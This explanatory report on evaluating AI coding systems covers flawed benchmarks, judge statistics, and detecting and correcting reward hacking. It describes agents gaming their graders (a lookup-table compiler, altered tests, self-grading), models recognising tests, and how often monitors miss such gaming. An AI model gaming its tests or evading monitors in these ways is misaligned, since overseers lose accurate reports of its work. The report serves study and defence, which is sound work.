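SWE-bench, a public set of programming problems released in 2023, shows how hard these faults can be to tell apart. Its problems come from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. The model is given the report and the code, and its fix has to pass hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

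OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of the 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. At least 82 of the problems (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so any fix that used a different name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

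OpenAI audited only the problems where faulty tests were most likely to turn up, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full set, and there may be more among the 362 it did not audit. The audit was also more likely to find tests that reject correct solutions than tests that are too lenient. o3 would probably have passed a lenient test every time, so the problem would not have been reviewed.

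If nobody could solve the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, so faulty grading could account for much of the slowdown. But models were also passing problems they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning roughly which software release had introduced it.

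To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question a model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem. All three models could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's identification number alone. The models had therefore seen some of the material, but the test did not measure how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

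OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. In one review, AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In another, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

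Models must have passed some of the broken tasks, because the best score of 80.3% is higher than the share of tasks that each review left unflagged. Some broken tasks had tests that checked too little. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in only 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models passed by copying solutions from the projects' version histories. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the full set, which estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure, which also counts tasks that are too easy to pass.

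### Checking a model judge against people

People cannot read 100,000 answers a day, so a company may use a model to judge work that tests cannot assess and have people check a sample of its verdicts. The sample must be random. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends tuning the judge on separate data so that the people's labels remain an independent check. As with training tasks, two people should first label some of the same cases separately to confirm that the criteria are clear.

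The size of the sample depends on the precision the company wants. If the judge agrees with people about 90% of the time, estimating that rate to within 2 points at 95% confidence takes

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 864 cases.

A margin of 5 points would require only about 138 cases. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, so ten attempts at each of 86 tasks would provide less information than 860 different tasks.

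High agreement can also mislead when most of the work is good. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target* (2026), a judge agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 answers by approving all of them, including the three that the researchers considered inaccurate. It is therefore better to measure how often the judge accepts correct work (its *sensitivity*) and how often it rejects wrong work (its *specificity*).

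*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. This judge would reject 10% of the invented assistant's correct work and accept 30% of its failures.

| Tasks | True success | Success according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Hard | 30% | 48% |
| All | 72% | 73.2% |

The overall figure is almost right only because the errors on easy and hard tasks nearly cancel out. The judge also makes improvements look smaller, so that a real gain of 10 points appears as 6. Lee and colleagues correct for this with a formula from 1978:

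true success = (reported success + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the hard tasks, this gives (0.48 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6 = 0.3. The corrected figure is still uncertain because people have to estimate the two error rates from a sample. If they checked 432 correct answers and 432 wrong ones, the success rate on hard tasks would have a margin of error of about 5 points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, then checking more of whichever kind of answer contributes more to the uncertainty, which here would be the wrong answers.

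The correction works when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Training can change those rates. Suppose an update leaves success on hard tasks at 30% but makes the failures more persuasive, so the judge accepts 40% of them instead of 30%. The judge would now accept 55% of all answers to these tasks, and the old correction would turn this into an estimated success rate of about 42%, an apparent gain of 12 points. People therefore have to check a new sample after each update. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target* reports doing this when a newer release replaced one of the models in the study.

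A new judge also needs to be checked, even if it agrees with people as often as the old one did. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared two judges that agreed with a human on 91.4% and 90.0% of verdicts. One tended to reject answers that the human accepted, and the other tended to accept answers that the human rejected. Switching from the stricter judge to the more lenient one could therefore raise a system's score even if the system hadn't changed, although the study's conclusions held with either judge.

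*Adapt or Calibrate* (2026) ran the same judge twice with identical instructions, and 5.5% of its labels changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends testing for specific biases, such as by showing a judge the same two answers in the opposite order to see whether its preference changes.

### Turning complaints into metrics

A judge needs criteria, and the developers may not know which ones matter to users. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to derive them from open-ended comments. Suppose one programmer complains that the invented assistant "rewrote a file I never mentioned", and another praises it for changing only the faulty line. A language model links each comment to what the assistant did and marks it as positive or negative. A second model then groups similar behaviour, good and bad, into a metric. These two comments might lead to the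 metric "keeps its changes within the request", with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour.

A model judge scores further work on each metric as good, bad or not applicable. AutoLibra compares these scores with people's comments to check whether the metrics capture what people care about. *Coverage* is the share of points in the comments that match one of the judge's findings. *Redundancy* is the share of findings that match no comment. The system tries different numbers of metrics and chooses the least redundant set among those with nearly the highest coverage. Coverage ranged from 60% for social conversations to 88% for web browsing, usually with six to ten metrics, and was less than five percentage points lower on comments the researchers had set aside.

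Human reviewers agreed with 92% of the judge's ratings, but they did not check the grouping step directly because doing so would have taken too long. A low redundancy score is not always desirable, since a finding that matches no comment may be a real fault the user missed. A company could use AutoLibra to decide what to add to its refreshed and guard sets, but it would still need tests for hidden faults.

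As the system changes, AutoLibra can add metrics without changing the old definitions, so the company can still compare versions. Zhu and colleagues also used the metrics to improve an agent's instructions for a puzzle game. Over three stages the agent's success rate rose by about 20%, though they had not optimised for it directly. In the last stage the agent began to overthink and its performance dipped. Because the metrics had become the target, it was useful to have a separate measure of success.

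### Variation between runs

These checks apply to one version at a time. Judging whether a method of self-improvement works is harder, because the same method can produce different results each time. Researchers at Salesforce tested this in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), using two methods that leave a model's weights fixed and let it write notes for later tasks. Agent Workflow Memory saves procedures that worked, and ReasoningBank also saves lessons from failures. The researchers ran each method three times on three sets of web-browsing tasks, mainly with GPT-5-mini, and compared the results with those of the same agent without a memory. On two of the sets, they also tried two shuffled task orders.

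On 180 tasks involving the code-hosting site GitLab, the gap between the agent's best and worst runs was 4.4 points without a memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Across both methods and 12 subject areas, variation between runs increased in 17 of 24 cases. Each estimate of variation comes from only three runs, so the individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

Early luck can explain some of this. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated distances with a formula for the shortest path across a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass, so the agent saved the trick and used it again. The earlier in a run the agent picked up this habit, the more often it relied on it later.

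The order of the tasks mattered more. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points over an agent without a memory in the standard order, a gain small enough to be chance (*p* = 0.23). In shuffled orders, its success rate was 4.5 points lower than that agent's. The standard order begins with easy tasks, on which the agent succeeds about 75% of the time, and success falls below 40% after about 150 tasks. Real users don't arrange their requests from easy to hard. ReasoningBank was less sensitive to order on a second set of tasks, so the size of the effect depends on the tasks.

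Ye and colleagues found that many of the saved notes recommended actions the agent could not take, such as calling a website's programming interface when it had only a browser. Giving the note-writing model the scoring criteria, error messages and clearer instructions recovered 31% of the loss in shuffled orders. The researchers do not know what caused the rest of the loss.

These results suggest treating a complete run of the loop as one observation, however many tasks it contains, though they do not show how much a loop that changes weights, such as Cursor's, would vary. If the invented assistant's results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, its developers would need about 16 runs of each of two update methods to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2 points. That is too many runs for every update, but they may be worth doing before adopting a new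 method. Live use provides only one run, so the developers would have to replay recorded tasks from the same starting checkpoint in several orders, including some that begin with hard tasks.

### Tests that the model recognises

An evaluation is weaker evidence if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mix of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked which were which. Given one of each at random, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

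The experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, so it does not show that they would notice one unprompted or act on it. Other evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models' behaviour changes little when they mention being tested, but also a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

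A company can make its evaluations harder to recognise by building them from recent requests and running them in the normal harness. It can also compare the results with a sample of live work. If the invented assistant deleted a failing test in 1 of 1,000 guard tasks but in 10 of 1,000 similar live tasks, its developers should rely on the live figure and find out what made the guard tasks different.

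## Detecting when the system games its reward

Suppose the invented assistant's reward rises for a week while its score on the sealed tests stays flat. It may have found a way around its grader, or it may be making more ordinary mistakes that the grader misses. The company needs to know which, because the two problems need different fixes. It can start with figures it already has and then look at individual tasks, though a real improvement can also set off any of these checks.

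| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Honest change that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the visible score with a hidden one | Tricks that work only on the tests the system can see | Tricks that fool both sets of tests | Real progress on the visible tasks that does not extend to harder hidden ones |
| Track behaviour that should stay stable | Widespread changes, such as more edits to tests | Rare gaming, and gaming through ordinary actions | Users start asking for different work |
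| Investigate sudden gains | The point at which a system finds an exploit | Exploits that spread slowly | A repaired tool or a real discovery |
| Read a random sample of transcripts | Kinds of gaming that nobody expected | Rare cases, and actions missing from the log | An unusual but valid method |
| Run a monitor on every task | Familiar kinds of gaming, on a large scale | Unfamiliar kinds, and single steps in long transcripts | A justified correction to a faulty test |
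| Recompute the result independently | Invented figures and altered graders | Flaws that the new calculation shares | A real gain too small to show up in the new measurement |

### Visible and hidden scores

In *SpecBench* (May 2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues built a benchmark for coding agents around the first of these checks. Each of its 30 tasks asks for a complete program, from a data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a specification and visible tests that check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests cover selecting, joining and grouping records separately, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The measure is

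Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The agents were Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode running models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax families. Most came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely, and weaker models had larger gaps between the two. Claude Code's average gap was 43 to 48 points. Each tenfold increase in program size added about 27 points to the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

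The most blatant case came from a task to write a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and wrote a "compiler" that looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

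Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, a program's features worked individually but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its features did not share information. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden results as reward hacking, and Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, criticises them for not separating gaming from ordinary failure. The criticism is fair, so SpecBench's gaps are better read as measuring how far visible tests overstate quality. A gap of zero can also mislead, because some compilers had no gap only because they did not work at all and failed both sets of tests.

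Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

A company learns more from a change in the gap between visible and hidden scores than from the gap's size, since the hidden tests may be harder. Suppose the invented assistant scores 80% on visible tasks and 74% on hidden ones, and an update raises these scores to 88% and 75%. The gap grows from 6 points to 13 because the visible score rises by eight points and the hidden score by only one. With 1,000 tasks in each set, the margin of error on that 7-point change is about 5 points, so the change is probably not due to chance. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found that most runs did at least slightly worse on held-out data, but the runs judged to be gaming had much larger gaps. The judge had seen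 the held-out scores, so its verdicts do not independently confirm that a large gap means gaming.

### An earlier study with a different measure

The appendix to *SpecBench* reprints an earlier study by the same team. The study's figures are not comparable with the benchmark's. In it, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each spent 100 steps optimising code. The visible score improved without any real gain in 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench, which involves speeding up small graphics-chip programs called kernels, and in 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of problems such as scheduling and packing.

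On KernelBench, the visible score was the kernel's speed when run alone, and the real score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. A real speedup in the kernel may not show up in the real score. If a kernel accounts for 1% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 0.5%, which normal variation between runs can hide. The 73.8% therefore probably includes some real but unimportant speedups. Even so, the gap between the share of tasks with visible gains and the share with real gains grew from 26.4 percentage points after ten steps to 57.8 after 100, so most of the extra optimisation improved only the visible score.

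The team also had the model review its own work for gaming whenever its visible score improved. This lowered the gaming rate on KernelBench from 78.5% to 59.1% but raised it on ALE-Bench from 44.1% to 64.8%, so self-review is a poor substitute for an outside check.

### Telling gaming from honest failure

Kezendirane offers a way to separate the two. In this experiment, an agent checks orders against delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can mark an order complete without checking it, or remove the order from the list.

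In three example runs, the agent handles only three of six orders correctly but scores 100%. In the first, it tries every order and makes mistakes on three. In the second, it handles three and marks all six complete. In the third, it handles three and deletes the rest from its list. To find out what raised the score, Kezendirane undoes the suspicious action and recalculates. Removing the unsupported marks or restoring the deleted orders lowers the score to 50%. The first run is honest, so there is nothing to undo and its score stays at 100%. The method cannot show whether an agent meant to cheat or was confused, but a company can repair the grader without knowing that.

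When the invented assistant edits a test, engineers could do the same by restoring the original test and running the new code against it. If the code still passes, it did not need the edit to pass. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every change to the tests as gaming, even in some runs where the agent's answer was correct. That suits a strict rule against changing tests, but it overstates how often gaming hid a wrong answer.

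### Behaviour rates, sudden gains and recomputation

Staff can track behaviour without knowing the right answer to any task, which is how Cursor noticed that its model was making fewer edits. For the invented assistant, useful rates include how often it edits tests, declines work, asks questions or finishes unusually fast. The company should choose the rates and alarm levels before training, and calculate them separately for easy and hard tasks so that a change in the mix of tasks does not set off an alarm.

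Suppose the assistant normally edits tests in 4% of tasks. In a daily sample of 5,000, chance alone would rarely take that figure above 4.8%. If the assistant began gaming another 1% of tasks by altering tests, the rate would rise to 5% and probably set off the alarm. If it spread the same amount of gaming across ten tricks, the rate of each would rise by only 0.1 percentage points and staff might notice nothing. They could also miss a slow change if they compared each day only with the day before. A rise of 0.1 points a day would take the rate from 4% to 7% in a month, so they should also compare each day's rate with the original checkpoint's.

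After a sudden gain, investigators can find the first version that had it, list what changed, and remove the changes one at a time to see when the gain disappears. A gain that comes from a handful of tasks is especially suspicious. In the SpecBench compiler run, the lookup table's visible score was 44 points higher than the real compiler's.

But a system can also raise its score by repairing a faulty grader. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring script that failed every test case whenever one failed. One version of the paper's agent included a patch that kept one failure from causing the whole evaluation to fail. From the log alone, this legitimate repair would look like a system interfering with its grader. A person should still approve any such patch.

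Recomputing the score can settle many of these cases. Someone outside the training team takes the finished work, runs it on a clean machine with the original tests and some new data, and calculates the score with separately written code. Results normally vary slightly with the hardware and random starting points, so the company should decide in advance how large a difference calls for an investigation.

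### How often agents game without being told to

Huang, Xu and colleagues measured this in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (September 2026). In the first experiment, they gave 17 models one session on each of 38 tasks and asked them to reach a pass mark. The instructions neither suggested nor forbade gaming. An evaluator read the full record of each session, helped by automatic checks for actions such as reading hidden answers or changing the grader.

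Agents gamed 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks, such as designing an experiment and reporting its results, and 2.9% of runs on narrow tasks that called for a specific piece of code. There were 105 cases, and every model gamed at least three tasks. Whether an agent gamed depended much more on the task than on the model. On one task, the agent had to certify how good a model was, and every model that attempted it built its own evaluation and graded itself. On another, models trained a text classifier on the test answers.

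These rates come from tasks with weaknesses that agents could exploit, and they could be very different for another set of tasks. Instructions probably matter too, since *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents rarely gamed tasks in preliminary runs when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. The tenfold difference between the two kinds of task still helps a company decide where to look for gaming. Tasks that required the invented assistant to choose its own tests and report its own results would need closer checks than ordinary bug fixes.

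Huang and colleagues also looked for the point where gaming first became visible in 57 of the sessions. They found it in 51, typically 71% of the way through, with 30 in the final third. About half of these points came after the agent encountered something like exposed answers or a lenient scoring rule. A reviewer who reads only the opening of a transcript will therefore miss most gaming, and the finished work alone won't show how the agent arrived at it.

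### A lineage in which gaming fell

Self-improvement does not always increase gaming. Srikanth and colleagues, also in September 2026, describe AIDE², which improves a research agent by rewriting its harness (the code around the model).

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task and sees a public score. When its budget runs out, it submits one solution, which AIDE² scores on private data the agent never sees. The agent's grade is its average private score across tasks. In the outer loop, another agent reads the grades and proposes a rewrite of the research agent, which AIDE² keeps only if the grade improves. Exploiting quirks of the public score therefore doesn't improve the research agent's grade unless it also raises the private score. But the outer agent sees the private grades, so over many proposals it could still tailor the research agent to them.

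Over eight days, AIDE² tested 99 rewrites and kept seven. To measure gaming, the researchers used kernel tasks that had not been used to choose the rewrites. They counted a kernel as gamed if it ran more than 2% faster alone but, when used to train a whole model, either crashed or lost over half of that speedup.

| Agent | Accepted rewrites | Share of 38 cases gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 55% |
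| Version 47 | 5 | 39% |
| Version 85 | 7 | 32% |
| Human-designed agent | – | 39% |

The percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is probably not due to chance alone, but the final version had only three fewer cases than the human-designed agent. All three versions come from one run, and the researchers work for Weco AI, which developed the human-designed agent and uses it in production.

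Private scoring may have helped, but the researchers did not run the same process with public scores for comparison. They also cannot say which rewrite caused the fall in gaming, because they measured it only three times, with five rewrites between the first and second measurements and two between the second and third. By the end, the agent had a new search method, much shorter prompts and a standing reminder that private data would decide its score. It also had a rule meant to avoid lucky high scores, but replaying the runs showed that it never changed the agent's choice of solution. Finding the cause would require removing each of the other changes in turn and measuring gaming again.

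The final 32% measures something different from the similar 30.5% that Huang and colleagues found on research tasks. The 32% counts speedups that mostly disappeared in use, including those achieved without gaming, while the 30.5% counts sessions in which an evaluator saw the agent exploit the scoring.

### What monitors find

A monitor can read far more transcripts than people can, but its accuracy depends heavily on the model and the material. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 5,021 examples of gamed and honest work. The *false-alarm rate*, the share of honest examples that a model wrongly flagged, ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. On transcripts of agents using tools over many steps, the four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 points less accurate than on the other examples, and they caught a much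 smaller share of the gaming. Those transcripts also differed in length and subject, so tool use may not be the cause, but they are the closest match to the invented assistant's work.

Finding the exact step where the gaming occurred is harder. Li and colleagues tested eight models on HackBench, a set of 169 transcripts from machine-learning research tasks. In 41 of these, the agents had gamed the task on their own, and in the other 128, the researchers had inserted the gaming into honest work. The typical transcript had over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which was gaming.

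*Precision* is the share of flagged commands that really were gaming, and *recall* is the share of gaming commands that the monitor flagged. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Li and colleagues calculated each figure for every transcript and then averaged the results across transcripts.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
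| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7% | 54.6% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2% | 57.9% | 50.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7% | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

Even the best monitor missed more than a quarter of the gaming commands in an average transcript. The monitors may do worse on gaming that nobody has found yet, because the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for the 41 natural cases, and HackBench leaves out any that it missed. Every transcript contains gaming, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the monitors would flag an agent that was not gaming its reward.

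Kezendirane tested detectors on 14 attempts at gaming and 35 honest failures. With one set of instructions, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught four attempts and flagged no honest failures. With another, it caught 13 but also flagged 20 honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught nine attempts with one false alarm. A simple program with two fixed rules caught all 14, also with one false alarm.

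The rules worked because Kezendirane already knew which tricks to look for. In another test, the agent padded its list with extra orders and completed them to raise its score. Gemini usually described this correctly but flagged none of the 30 cases, even when its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress. In a repeat test, the small model was given the full transcript and flagged all 25 gaming cases and none of 25 similar but honest ones, but its explanations described actions that had never happened. A company can use fixed rules for known exploits and a capable monitor for variations on them, but people still have to look for new kinds of gaming and check the evidence behind each flag.

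### The review load

Suppose the invented assistant games 1% of its 100,000 daily tasks. A monitor catches 90% of those cases and has a false-alarm rate of 2%, close to the best result in *RH-Detect*.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| All | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

Only 31% of the flags are correct, because honest tasks outnumber gamed ones by 99 to 1. At three minutes each, checking every flag would take 144 hours a day, or 18 people working eight-hour days. A check takes three minutes only if the monitor points to the right step. Reading a million-character transcript in full would take a person more than ten hours.

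When gaming becomes rarer, the number of flags to check falls much less than the gaming does. If the assistant gamed only 0.1% of its tasks, the monitor would still flag 2,088 a day, and only 90 of those, about 4%, would be actual gaming. A rise in flags also doesn't necessarily mean more gaming. If the false-alarm rate went from 2% to 2.5%, daily flags would rise from the original 2,880 to 3,375 with no change in the assistant's behaviour.

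An automatic second check would help more than faster reading. For each flagged task, a program could restore the original tests and rerun the code on a clean machine. If this kept 90% of the real cases and cleared 90% of the false alarms, people would have 1,008 flags to review, 80% of them real, which would take about 50 hours. This only works if the second check makes different mistakes from the monitor, and another model reading the same transcript might make the same ones.

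### A sampling plan

The company does not have to review every flag to learn what is going wrong, because hundreds of gamed tasks may rely on the same few exploits. One confirmed example of an exploit is enough to start fixing it. Without the second check, a plan for the invented assistant might look like this.

| Cases reviewed each day | Number | Minutes each | Hours | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
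| Random flagged tasks | 200 | 3 | 10 | Estimate how many flags are real and identify common exploits |
| Random unflagged tasks | 100 | 9 | 15 | Find what the monitor misses |
| Known cases of gaming | 20 | 3 | 1 | Check that reviewers still recognise gaming |

This takes 26 hours a day instead of 144. Unflagged tasks get more time because the monitor has not marked a place to look.

If staff find real gaming in 31% of the 200 sampled flags, the margin of error is about 6 points, so an estimated 700 to 1,100 or so of that day's flagged tasks were gamed. Staff can also review the most suspicious or dangerous flags, such as those involving customer data, but should leave those results out of the estimate because it depends on a random sample.

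The sample of unflagged tasks is useful only over a longer period. Reviewers who check 100 of these tasks a day would expect to find about three gamed tasks in a month if the monitor were missing 100 a day, and about 15 if it were missing 500. Most days they would find nothing, so they should not relax the check after a quiet week. They should also sample open-ended tasks more heavily than routine fixes, given the rates Huang and colleagues found, and weight the results to match the assistant's normal mix of work.

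Staff can mix known examples of gaming into the review queue without telling the reviewers which they are. They can also run the same examples through each new version of the monitor to see whether its detection rate has fallen. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) offers a way to produce more examples. It plants loopholes in 89 coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. Planted cases test only the kinds of gaming that someone has thought of, so they cannot replace the random samples.

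When reviewers confirm an exploit, they should estimate how common it is and then search all transcripts for it. If 20 of the 200 flagged tasks they reviewed used the same trick, about 288 of that day's flags probably did. An engineer can write a fixed rule to detect the trick and run it on all 100,000 transcripts, including those the monitor passed. Training the assistant against the monitor's verdicts is a separate decision, because it could teach the assistant to avoid flags while still gaming its reward.

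## Correcting a system that has learned to game its reward

Suppose reviewers confirm that the hypothetical assistant alters failing tests in 1,000 of its 100,000 daily tasks. An engineer could make the tests read-only that afternoon, but the assistant would still tend to try to alter them, so the company also has to correct the model and the records it learned from. A sensible order is to stop the affected training, preserve the evidence, find the fault, repair it, remove tainted data, choose a checkpoint to restart from, and test the retrained model for related behaviour.

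### Finding the fault

Training should stop first because each update can strengthen the system's habit of gaming its reward. If the system updates every five hours, a week's delay would add more than 30 updates. Staff should then copy the checkpoints, transcripts, rewards and grader code before anyone changes them. If an engineer fixes the grader without keeping the old version, nobody can rerun it later to find what else it wrongly passed.

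OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a mostly harmless habit to its source. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. Staff found that answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. They then compared training answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same task that did not. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The invented assistant's developers could likewise compare attempts that altered a test with attempts at the same task that did not, and see which part of the score favoured the alteration.

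| Where the fault lies | Typical sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Bad attempts are missing from the log or carry the wrong label | Count them, as Cursor did with broken tool calls |
| Reward | The individual measurements are right, but the total favours unwanted behaviour | Change what earns points, as Cursor did when its model asked too many questions |
| Grader or environment | Work passes but fails an independent check | Correct the check, remove leaked answers and protect the tests |
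| Instructions | The request permits the shortcut or leaves the rule out | State the rule, then check whether the gaming stops |

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from loosely constrained environments but calls the boundary fuzzy, because the two together define the task. In *Maco-RL* (2026), the problem was mainly the environment. Coding models copied fixes from a project's version history and took working code from spare copies of the program. The developers removed the history and the spare copies. They also isolated and restored the test files so that a model's changes to them could not affect its final score.

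A faulty reward may need a new structure as well as new weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that could earn points for its behaviour whether or not its answer was correct. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and adjusting the weights would only have moved the gaming elsewhere. The remedy was to award behaviour points only when the answer was correct. The invented assistant would then earn nothing for clearly explaining a wrong repair, as long as the correctness check worked.

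Rewriting the instructions is easy but unreliable. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models still cheated at some games when their instructions forbade it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that prohibitions in the training prompt delayed and reduced gaming but did not prevent it. This is unsurprising, because the reward still favoured gaming.

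### Removing what the system has learned

Repairing the reward changes the scores of future attempts but does not undo earlier updates, and further training may not correct the behavior they taught. Suppose the invented assistant has come to alter the tests in 99% of its attempts at one kind of task, and after the repair all those attempts fail. If the training program compares eight attempts at each task, there is a 92% chance that all eight alter the tests and score 0, leaving no difference in score to learn from. Even when training does discourage the trick, the assistant may stop only on training servers, where the tests are read-only, and keep altering customers' tests, which are still easy to change.

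Some researchers try to confine unwanted behaviour to a part of the model that they can remove. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found that such a method failed when the reward favoured gaming so strongly that the model tried it on every task. The method left the reward unchanged, so the model never learned the intended behaviour.

Developers also need to clean the records of a model's answers, because answers written during training can become examples for later models. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured mentions of goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned goblins too, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against this in Codex, its coding product.

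A small share of bad examples can be enough to start gaming. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle inside a small program. The models could solve the puzzle or cheat, for instance by rewriting the test. With reinforcement learning alone, six of eight models did not learn to cheat. The researchers then trained those models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. These had got through a common filter that keeps every example that passes the test. When reinforcement learning followed, several models began cheating, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 96% of its final attempts. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever cheated.

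The monitor in the earlier example would miss 100 of the invented assistant's 1,000 gamed tasks, so about 0.1% of the unflagged records would come from gamed tasks. Khalifa and colleagues did not test a share this low, so it may or may not be safe. Engineers could reduce this share further by running a fixed rule for the known trick on every record and discarding any work that fails the original tests.

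The restart checkpoint should date from before the gaming began, which may be well before anyone noticed it. The preserved transcripts can show when the trick first appeared, but the model may have started to change earlier. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked a warning measure, calculated on a fixed set of coding examples, through training. The measure began to rise about 40 training steps before the gaming did and about 45 before wider misbehaviour. It is therefore safer to restart from a checkpoint somewhat earlier than the first confirmed case.

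Going back to an earlier checkpoint also discards real improvements. If the invented assistant's sealed score had risen from 72% to 73% since the chosen checkpoint, its developers would lose that point and try to regain it by retraining on the cleaned records. If the gaming went back months, they might keep the current model and train the behaviour out of it. They would then need much more testing, because they would be starting from the affected weights.

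### From gaming to wider misbehaviour

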